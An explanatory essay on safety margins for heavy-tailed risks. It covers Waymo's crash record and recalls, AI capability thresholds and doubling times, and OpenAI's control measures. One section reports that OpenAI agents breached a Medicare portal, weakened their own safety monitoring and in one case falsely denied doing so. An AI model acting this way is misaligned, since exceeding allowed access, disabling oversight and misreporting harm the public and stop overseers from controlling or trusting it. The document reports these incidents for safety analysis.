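Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about probability, rejects forecasts of this kind where tails are heavy. In *The Black Swan* (2007), he argues that past data are little help in estimating the probability of the most extreme events, but that people can often know how such events would affect them. He therefore advises people to base decisions on the consequences and limit how much they can lose.

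In Taleb's best-known illustration, a farmer feeds a turkey for 1,000 days and then kills it. Each feeding strengthens the turkey's evidence that people are kind. By the 3/*n* rule, 1,000 safe days would put the daily risk below 0.3%. The arithmetic is correct, but the bound applies to the next day only if that day is like the earlier ones, and the turkey cannot test that from its record.

A limit on losses makes the average loss less sensitive to errors in estimating the tail. Suppose the smallest loss is 1 unit and the probability that a loss exceeds *x* units is either 1/*x* or 1/*x*². An analyst with little data may not be able to tell which. The average loss is infinite under the first formula and 2 units under the second. If a contract or a physical barrier caps every loss at 1,000 units, the averages become 7.9 and 2.0. The analyst still doesn't know which formula is right, but the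 two averages now differ by a factor of only about four.

A low speed limit in the warehouse is a cap of this kind. Littlewood and Strigini gave similar advice based on the limits of testing. They suggested designing systems so that nobody has to rely on software being extremely reliable. They cited British nuclear power guidelines under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Other protections had to cover the remaining risk.

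The results on tail forecasts partly support Taleb. All eleven models did worse on real prompts than forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute this to a rare kind of input missing from the test, which is close to Taleb's complaint about past data. The forecasts also cover only the probability of a harmful answer, not how much harm it would do. An extremely heavy tail is most likely in the amount of harm, since a probability can't exceed 100%.

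But the same research also gives a reason to keep using forecasts. When test queries resembled later ones, most forecasts were accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a 1% risk, which a test of 900 queries with no failures could not do. Limits on exposure also make a system less useful. A warehouse vehicle that always drives slowly moves fewer pallets, and to decide whether that is worthwhile, its owner needs some estimate of how often a faster vehicle would hit someone.

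A developer can combine the two by releasing a system in stages, as Rushby and colleagues describe for aircraft. For example, a company might test a model on 1,000 queries, then allow 10,000, and raise the limit tenfold each time the results match the forecast. Each forecast then has to extend to only ten times as many queries as the previous stage. A dangerous kind of prompt that makes up one query in 10,000 would have a 63% chance of appearing in the 10,000-query stage, whereas a company that went straight to a million queries would receive about 100 of them. The gradual approach works only if someone notices the first failure and it is small enough to recover from.

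## Better prediction and the robotaxi record

Robotaxi companies have also expanded in stages, collecting data and fixing failures as they appeared. Each round of retraining should produce a better predictor, and its average error usually falls. Whether the worst failures also become rarer depends on how many kinds of failure there are and whether each fix works.

### Koopman's count of surprises

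The engineer Philip Koopman, one of the researchers who checked the following-distance rule, illustrates the difficulty in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) with an imaginary car that meets an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles on average. Its developer drives it for a billion miles, sees about 1,000 surprises, and only then repairs the software for every kind of surprise that appeared. How much the repairs help depends on how many kinds of surprise there are. The table assumes that every kind is equally common and that every repair works.

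| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Expected sightings of each kind during the test | 10 | 0.01 |
| Share of kinds that the test reveals | nearly all | about 1% |
| Average distance between surprises after the repairs | about 22 billion miles | 1.01 million miles |

The chance that the test misses a particular kind is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, for the first car and e^(−0.01), or about 99%, for the second. To halve the second car's surprises, the developer would have to drive about 69 billion miles, roughly 250 times as far as Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven without a human driver by June 2026.

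A developer can tell the two cases apart before the test ends. After 500 million miles, fewer than 1% of the first car's surprises would be of a new kind, compared with more than 99% of the second car's. If nearly every failure is of a new kind, further repairs will achieve little.

Real roads probably have both common and rare kinds of surprise. Suppose half the surprises come from 50 common kinds and half from 50,000 rare ones, with the same frequencies as before. The first billion miles of testing and repair would double the distance between surprises, to about 2.02 million miles. The second billion would raise it only to 2.04 million, so a developer who expected the early progress to continue would greatly overestimate the later gains.

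In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman warns that driving cars and fixing the failures that occur may never make them safe enough. He thinks cars will also need a way to detect surprises and stay safe when they happen.

Familiar objects can combine in ways that surprise a self-driving car. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares two scenes that each contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. If the person is resting a hand on a fixed signpost, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go, but if the person is a construction worker holding up the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it round. A hundred familiar features can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so ordinary streets could produce many surprises.

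### More data and large errors

A mathematical result from October 2026 shows a similar gap between typical and rare errors. *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Risk Minimization on Entry-Wise I.I.D. Heavy-Tailed Data* (Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima, 2026) studies linear regression, in which a program learns weights from examples and uses them to predict a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. The inputs are heavy-tailed, and the chance that one exceeds a large value *x* falls in proportion to 1/*x*^α. Here α is between 0 and 2, which makes the variance of the inputs infinite.

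Let *n* be the number of training examples divided by the number of inputs. When *n* is large,

- the typical (median) error shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/α)
- the chance of an error above any fixed size shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*.

With normally distributed inputs, the typical error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to *n*^(−1/2), but the chance of a large error falls exponentially. The next table shows the effect of ten times as much data when α is 1.5 and the chance of a large error starts at 1%.

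| | Heavy-tailed inputs | Normal inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error | 22% of its earlier size | 32% of its earlier size |
| Chance of a large error | 0.1% | less than 1 in a quadrillion |

Typical errors fall quickly in the heavy-tailed problem, so a developer who looked only at them would think it was the easier one. According to Takanami and colleagues, they fall quickly because a training example with a huge value in one input reveals a lot about that input's weight. But a new case may have its huge value in a different input, which multiplies whatever error remains in that input's weight.

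The 1/*n* rule also follows from the trade-off between buffer length and prediction error. The prediction errors have the same tail exponent, α, as the inputs, so the chance that an error exceeds a fixed buffer is proportional to *s*^α. Since *s* shrinks as *n*^(−1/α), that chance falls as 1/*n*. To make failures ten times rarer when α is 1.5, a designer can collect ten times as much data or make the buffer 4.6 times as long.

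A better learning method would not improve the rate. The researchers also analyse the best possible predictor for a version of this problem, which is given the true distributions of the weights and the noise, and its chance of a large error also falls as 1/*n*. They derived these results with the replica method, a statistical physics technique that does not give a full proof, but simulations agreed closely. The theory covers a linear problem with independent inputs, which is far simpler than driving. Surprises for Koopman's second car would fall even more slowly than 1/*n*, with about 90% remaining after ten times as many test miles.

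### Training aimed at the tail

Developers can also change the training goal. In reinforcement learning, they often score each run by how unsafe it was and limit the average score. Suppose the limit is 10. A program that scores 5 in 99 runs out of 100 and 500 in the other averages 9.95, so it passes despite its occasional disasters.

*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem "expectation myopia". Other researchers have tried to limit the average cost of the worst runs, or to fit a curve to the tail, but both methods need examples of rare failures. The program also changes with every update, so earlier runs soon become a poor guide to its behaviour.

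SteinGate avoids estimating the tail directly. The developer first specifies a reference distribution, which describes an acceptable pattern of costs. The method then compares recent runs with it, using the inequality

risk of the current program ≤ risk under the reference + *B* × discrepancy.

The discrepancy measures how far the recent costs depart from the reference, and *B* is a constant that depends on the reference and the chosen measure of risk. Training improves the program's performance while the right-hand side stays within the developer's risk budget, and switches to only reducing cost once the right-hand side exceeds that budget. For example, if the risk under the reference is 1% and the second term is 3%, the program's risk is at most 4%, so training for performance can continue under a budget of 5%.

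In simulated control tasks, Chemingui and colleagues found that the method made violations during training rarer and less severe, while performing competitively with other methods. However, the guarantee depends on the quality of the reference, which the developer has to supply. Training will treat harmless behaviour as dangerous if the reference is too strict, and will let dangerous behaviour pass if it is too loose.

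The method also caps every cost at the safety limit, so a run that exceeds the limit by 1% counts the same as one that exceeds it a hundredfold. That suits hazards where any violation is a disaster, but it discards how far each run exceeds the limit, which is the information that matters most when losses have a heavy tail. Like the training that makes failures predictable, the method cannot protect against a hazard that never occurs in the training runs.

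### Waymo's record through June 2026

The largest body of evidence on whether better prediction makes driving safer comes from Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Their rate of crashes that seriously injured or killed someone was 0.01 per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers. Waymo's cars were in about 3 such crashes, and human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance.

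Luck cannot account for most of the difference. With three observed crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number reaches about nine, which would still be 85% below the benchmark. Less serious crashes were also rarer. Crashes with any reported injury and crashes in which an airbag went off were each 82% below the benchmark.

Waymo compiled these figures itself from police reports and the crash reports it must file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. It publishes the underlying data so that others can repeat the calculation. The benchmark comes from police records of crashes in the same areas, weighted toward the districts where Waymo drives most. The comparison covers cities with little snow and excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for statistical analysis. The record is therefore strong evidence about city streets in mild climates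 but provides almost no evidence about freeways.

Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, objects that the average human driver is too easy a standard, because it is unfair to compare a new car full of safety equipment with a population that includes drunk drivers and 20-year-old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect of its cars on the roads as they are. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models. The serious-injury comparison is probably biased against Waymo, because the benchmark does not correct for the many crashes that people fail to report.

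The improvement varies greatly between kinds of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars were in 15 crashes with injuries, compared with 404 expected from human drivers. For front-to-rear crashes with injuries, the count was 88, compared with 169 expected. Front-to-rear crashes made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. They include cases where another driver runs into the back of a robotaxi, which the robotaxi's own predictions can do less to prevent.

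### Fatal crashes and the 275-million-mile test

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation estimated how far a self-driving fleet would have to drive to show that it kills no more people per mile than human drivers do. The US then had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, a fleet needs to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher.

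Waymo's total is 1% short of that distance, but those miles include two fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. The Waymo did nothing to cause the crash. In September 2025, a motorcyclist died in Tempe, Arizona, after running into the back of a Waymo. The human rate includes deaths regardless of who is to blame, so a fair comparison has to include both. Two deaths raise the required distance to about 580 million miles, more than twice as far as Waymo had driven.

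Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it considers the mileage too small for a significant result. Its serious-injury figure includes them, so there can have been at most about three. Two deaths in 271.3 million miles give a 95% upper bound of about 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly twice the national human rate of 1.09, and a third death would raise the bound to about 2.9. The true rate could also be far below the human one. The national rate is only a rough standard for Waymo, since it includes freeways and country roads.

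These miles come from many versions of the software. Waymo combines them because each version alone would have too few miles for useful comparisons. But Koopman points out that every software update makes past data a less reliable guide to future safety, since it could introduce a major problem.

### Stopped school buses

A Waymo software update caused such a problem in 2025. American drivers must normally stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The update, released on 20 August, added a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), after a car stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes wrongly determined that it was in the bus's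 way, and the car drove on while the lights were still flashing.

The first known case occurred on 22 September. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The feature that caused the problem had been harmless before the new predictions, so the miles Waymo had driven until then provided no evidence about this failure.

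The repair may not have worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) describes an NHTSA filing of 6 November 2026 that opened a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified occurred after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished the update. The query is not a finding against Waymo, which says it has had no citations since March. The total number of incidents is not public, so outsiders cannot calculate whether incidents became rarer per mile.

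Koopman cites a March 2026 report in *Wired* that a school district tried without success to help Waymo train its cars to stop for buses. He speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one network learns the whole task from sensor data to driving. If such a network learns a bad behavior, engineers may struggle to find training examples that correct it.

School buses are unlike the 100,000 surprises in Koopman's example because they are common and Waymo knew about the problem. The example also assumed that every fix works. If one kind of surprise in ten can't be fixed, the car with 100 kinds will never average more than about 10 million miles between surprises.

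### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly had trouble with closed freeway lanes in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the dates of the incidents up to June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the later incidents, based on the November recall documents. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) covers the regulators' response.

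| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has changed its procedures. |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day. |
| 16–29 June | Waymo installs new software and begins to return to freeways on 25 June. |
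| 1 October–6 November | Cars enter closed lanes eight times. |
| 9 November | Cars enter closed lanes three more times. NHTSA announces the school bus query on the same day. |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. |
| The following week | Waymo stops freeway trips throughout the United States. |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls. |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. According to Rivers, the day after three cars entered a construction zone, another tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

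One of the November recalls concerns closed lanes and still had no final remedy at the end of the month. The other concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. That recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the software update for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

Each November recall covers 4,488 vehicles, according to both Rivers and Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871 vehicles, but that is the official figure for the June recall.

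In June, Waymo gave two causes for the failures. Sometimes the software did not recognise the construction zone, and sometimes it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Better cone detection would address only the first cause, and a longer following distance would address neither.

The June software may still have reduced the failures. The fleet had grown by November, and nobody can compare entries per mile before and after the update without Waymo's freeway mileage. But the update did not make the failures rare enough for California, and Waymo itself then left the freeways.

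The failures also came in groups, with five cars on 19 April and seven on 18 May. All the cars run much the same software, so a scene that causes one to fail can cause the next to fail too. Human drivers also make mistakes, but they do not all start making the same new mistake at once. The average number of crashes per mile does not measure this risk of common-mode failure.

### Operating limits and software repairs

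When Waymo keeps its cars off freeways, they can't enter a closed freeway lane. This limit works as soon as it takes effect, and the only prediction it needs is which road the car is on. A software repair takes weeks or months and works only if the new predictor recognises the next closed lane. Waymo had also imposed limits before fixing its software after a car drove onto a flooded road. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) concerns a recall of 3,791 vehicles that Waymo reported on 1 May. By 20 April, Waymo had restricted driving in bad weather and changed its maps while it was still developing the software remedy.

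A limit prevents some failures, but it also stops all the trips that would have gone well. Suppose a fleet drives a million freeway miles a week and enters closed lanes twice. Keeping the fleet off the freeway would then give up 500,000 miles of service for each entry it prevents. If each mile is worth a dollar to the company and its passengers, each prevented entry costs $500,000. If a collision with road workers would do $10 million of harm, the limit is worthwhile when more than one entry in 20 would end in such a collision.

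The passengers also have to travel some other way. If human drivers take over those million miles, and the difference in safety is the same as on Waymo's city streets, they will have about 0.2 more serious-injury crashes a week. The limit then reduces serious injuries only if more than one entry in ten would have caused a serious injury. The fleet's mileage and number of entries are invented, and nobody knows whether Waymo's advantage on city streets carries over to freeways. Still, the calculation shows that a limit on a fairly safe system can harm people as well as cost money.

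The eleven entries in October and November caused no collisions, but eleven is too few to decide the matter. By the reasoning behind the 3/*n* rule, eleven entries without a collision rule out only a risk above about 24% per entry, and both break-even points, one in 20 and one in ten, are well below that.

Narrower limits preserve more service but rely more on prediction. Waymo's June remedy changed operations to keep cars out of planned construction zones, and its new software slowed cars when it detected that they might be in one. The first measure depends on accurate information about closures and does not cover unplanned ones. The second uses a conservative detection threshold, so it fails when the car detects no sign of a construction zone. After the closures in Phoenix, Waymo returned to the freeways with changed procedures, and cars entered closed lanes again within about a month.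 The next reported entries after the June update came about three months later.

Waymo also has people who assist its cars remotely, and it expanded their role in construction zones in June. Koopman considers such assistants essential for rare scenes, but lists four conditions for them to work. The car has to request help when it needs it, and the assistant has to understand the scene, have enough time and control to act, and be right. Machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar scenes, so the first condition is often the hardest to meet.

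### Average harm and repeated failures

Waymo replies that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and that its cars have far fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. This is a strong argument, because its cars were in 3 serious-injury crashes, while human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance. If one of the eleven closed-lane entries had seriously injured someone, Waymo's total would have risen only to 4. A company that had waited until its cars could handle every construction zone would have prevented none of the roughly 55 crashes that Waymo's cars avoided. Waymo cites a RAND study that found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

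Koopman accepts that self-driving cars should cause no more harm on average than human drivers, but regards this as only the first requirement. He imagines a future in which they cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a crossing near a school, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He expects that people would reject this. He therefore proposes several separate requirements that the cars must meet however good their average record is, including no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group and no unjustified breaking of traffic rules.

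So far, Waymo's injury data do not show a shift of risk from passengers to people outside the car. Its cars were in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from human drivers, and injuries to cyclists also fell sharply. But schoolchildren getting off buses and workers in closed lanes are small groups, so the danger to them could increase without noticeably changing these totals. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

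The harmless incidents are also useful as warnings. Eleven cars entered closed lanes without hurting anyone, partly because of where the workers happened to be, and as Koopman writes, "Getting lucky doesn't scale." Treating these incidents as evidence of safety would be a mistake similar to NASA's when it took the partial erosion of the *Challenger*'s O-rings as evidence of a safety factor.

Waymo's low average harm matters more than its odd failures when the choice is between robotaxis and human drivers on city streets. That average is a much weaker argument for returning the cars to freeways. It includes no freeway comparison, and the people most at risk on freeways are road workers, whom the cars rarely meet on the streets the average covers.

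## Margins around general-purpose AI models

Companies that train general-purpose AI models guard against some disasters that have never happened, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, or AI speeding up AI research until people can no longer supervise it. Waymo can count how often its cars enter closed lanes, but these companies have no past cases from which to estimate a failure rate. Instead, they measure what a model can do and try to strengthen their safeguards before it gains the abilities that would make these disasters possible.

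### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company plans to apply stricter safeguards. Tests can underestimate a model's ability, and models improve between tests, so a cautious company sets the threshold below the level it considers dangerous.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set a margin in terms of "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. Anthropic planned to test its models each time their effective compute grew fourfold, and each test was meant to give a warning about sixfold below the dangerous level. In the worst case, a model narrowly avoids the warning and then grows fourfold before the next test, which leaves a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 for errors in the test itself.

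The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" and uses alert thresholds to show when a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets two capability levels. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. For AI research, High means roughly that the model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. One sign of Critical is that, for several months, developing a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

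A test may also fail to show which side of a threshold a model is on. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which it called AI Safety Level 3, without having determined that the model needed them. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for earlier models but could not do so for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force at the time, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. By the reasoning behind Chow's rule, even a 1% chance of danger justifies safeguards that would prevent the harm, if the harm would be more than 100 times as great as the burden of the safeguards.

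The safeguards themselves included all three kinds of margin:

- Classifiers checked conversations and blocked those that seemed to concern such weapons, which is a conservative threshold.
- Access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, required approval from two people, which is redundancy.
- A limit on the rate at which data could leave the company's systems gave security staff a buffer of time. If the weights filled 1 terabyte and the limit were 10 megabytes per second, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy them.

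### The doubling time

The gap between a trigger and the feared level has to cover all the progress a model makes before the next test. If capability doubles every *d* months, then over *t* months it grows by a factor of

2^(*t*/*d*).

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, tracks their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. In 2025 METR estimated that the horizon was doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months by November 2026. The last column of the table allows two more months to install safeguards after a test, and the last row shows what would happen if the doubling time halved again.

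| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 3.6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.7-fold |
| 1.8 months | 3.2-fold | 10-fold | 22-fold |

Suppose a company fears models with a time horizon of 100 hours and tests every six months. Using the seven-month doubling time, it sets its trigger at 55 hours. A model that tests at 54 hours should then reach about 98 hours by the next test. If the doubling time is really 3.6 months, the model passes 100 hours after about three months, when no test is scheduled, and reaches 171 hours by the next test.

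The company could instead test every three months, or lower the trigger to 31 hours. The lower trigger would bring in the safeguards about three months earlier, so the company would pay for them while the model was not yet dangerous. Either remedy works only until the doubling time changes again, so the company needs to forecast the rate as well as measure the model.

### What a time horizon measures

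Time horizons are useful for tracking the pace of progress on long tasks, but they are a poor measure of danger. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a model that is good at them may be much better or worse at helping with a biological weapon. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers, and cautions that other work may not have sped up as much.

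The 50% success rate also suits few safety questions. Suppose a model has a horizon of 27 hours at 50% success, the highest that METR reported for public models in November 2026, and that its chance of success follows a logistic curve. If its horizon for 80% success is a fifth as long, or 5.4 hours, the same curve gives a horizon of about 8 minutes for 99% success and about 350 hours for 10% success. The 8-minute horizon matters to someone who wants to rely on the model. For misuse, the 350-hour horizon could matter more, because a criminal who can try repeatedly may need only one success in ten. Both figures extend the curve well beyond the range where it was assumed to fit, so they only illustrate how much the horizon depends on the chosen success rate.

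Another weakness is the small number of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January update were eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). METR also measures public models, sometimes well after their release, and skips some releases, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A company may already be using a stronger model internally.

Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*. No measure of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does for temperature, so a model with twice the time horizon is not twice as capable, let alone twice as dangerous. The doubling calculation still applies if a company defines its threshold as a time horizon. If the company is worried about something else, such as a model's ability to help with weapons, it has to find out how fast that ability is growing.

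### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

One of the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, is a rate of progress. The company meets it if AI doubles the pace at which its models improve. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), a year must bring as much progress as two years would have brought at the old pace, and the automation of research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the change. The threshold is met whether Anthropic observes the doubling or expects it.

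Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration below a factor of 2, though SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident of this than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less reassuring. It gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR, which read both versions, calculated from the private figures that one early indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

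METR concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. METR (2026) had also criticised the February report, finding that a staff survey in it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and the way it framed its questions.

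METR also made its own estimate by examining internal data and interviewing roughly 15 employees from August to October. Most of the team concluded that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, a figure that Brinsa describes as subjective. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that one estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies.

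A threshold of 2 is hard to apply to a quantity this uncertain. In METR's main analysis, an index of benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the interval kept the same proportions, its upper end would be below 2 only for estimates below about 1.36. A company that wanted to rule out a doubling, as Anthropic had tried to rule out help with weapons in 2025, would therefore have had to act at about 1.36. The figure of 1.97 came from a different indicator, but if that indicator was similarly uncertain, 1.97 was far too high to rule out a doubling.

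Anthropic could also have used an indicator that rises earlier. In informal polls in October, its staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026) shows in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how that figure could be consistent with only a doubling of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

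Cotra's simple model gives researchers' labour and computing power for experiments equal weight in finding better methods. If the company has no extra computing power, finding better methods *k* times as fast takes *k*² times as much labour. To double overall progress, it has to find better methods two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times as much labour. The labour needed then rises as the easy ideas run out, perhaps to tenfold. A trigger based on researchers' speed could give a much earlier warning than one based on finished models, but people judge their own speed badly, so it could also cause more false alarms.

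### A threshold met by expectation

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its general pace of progress, not on the performance of the models it already had. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain about this. The statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research.

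Zinner points out an advantage of acting on expectation, which is that the research behind faster progress is already over by the time a benchmark shows it. In its filing of 2 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had in the past identified a significant acceleration only afterwards. A company that waits to observe a doubling may therefore act only when the buffer is gone.

However, the margin is then only as good as the forecast. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A company that relied on that forecast would not have expected to meet the threshold. Outsiders also cannot check Anthropic's forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had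 found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. The redactions covered forecasts for future models.

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop development. Its plans include recording critical development work and using AI to look for worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems. It also publishes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Zinner quotes it as saying "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The early trigger therefore gives the company more time to prepare and monitor while the models continue to improve.

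### OpenAI's incidents and pause

In 2026, some of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, went beyond what the company intended. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). METR has separately investigated how agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

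On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Calculations that count monitoring as a backup assume that it keeps working when the agent fails, so the cause matters less for them than the fact that an agent's failure can weaken the monitoring.

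The 19 cases do not give a failure rate, because the total number of tasks is missing. They are more useful as near misses. OpenAI had already announced a two-week pause in some of its training on 18 August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). After a research model later gained limited internet access, the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the system the company has used since. The table sorts the parts of that system by the kind of protection they provide.

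| Measure | Kind of protection | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training has no live internet access | Operating limit | The barrier holding |
| OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment | Redundancy, as a second check on the barrier | The testing models noticing weaknesses that the designers missed |
| A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order | Limit on exposure | Someone noticing the problem and giving the order |
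| A review comes before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release | Conservative threshold, if doubt blocks the move | Tests that reveal the danger |
| Safety cases set out the evidence that a model is safe | Support for the review | The argument being sound |

The internet restriction depends least on predicting what a model will do, much as keeping a self-driving car off freeways protects road workers there whether or not its software detects them. The restriction also rules out any training that needs the live internet. The tests by other models protect less if the models all miss the same problems, as language models often do.

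The 35 seconds work like the response time in the formula for following distance. If 1,000 agents each take one action every two seconds, they take 17,500 actions between the halt order and the stop. But if it takes an hour to notice the problem, the agents will already have taken 1.8 million actions before the order. Cutting the 35 seconds to 10 would then reduce the total by less than 1%, so faster detection would help far more. A deployment limit based on a tail forecast could reduce the number of agents exposed to a problem.

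### The Climb to Armageddon argument

All these measures aim to prevent failures or postpone them. Three philosophers argue that this could make things worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, a paper subtitled *A Climb to Armageddon?*, begin with a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so a kind onlooker should refuse. Their argument about AI has four premises:

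1. A safety failure will certainly occur. By failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we should not do it.

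It follows that we should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle in which anyone who rejects the conclusion must say which premise is false. They do not apply the argument to sterilising surgical instruments or checking aeroplanes, because those precautions do not obviously make later failures more harmful.

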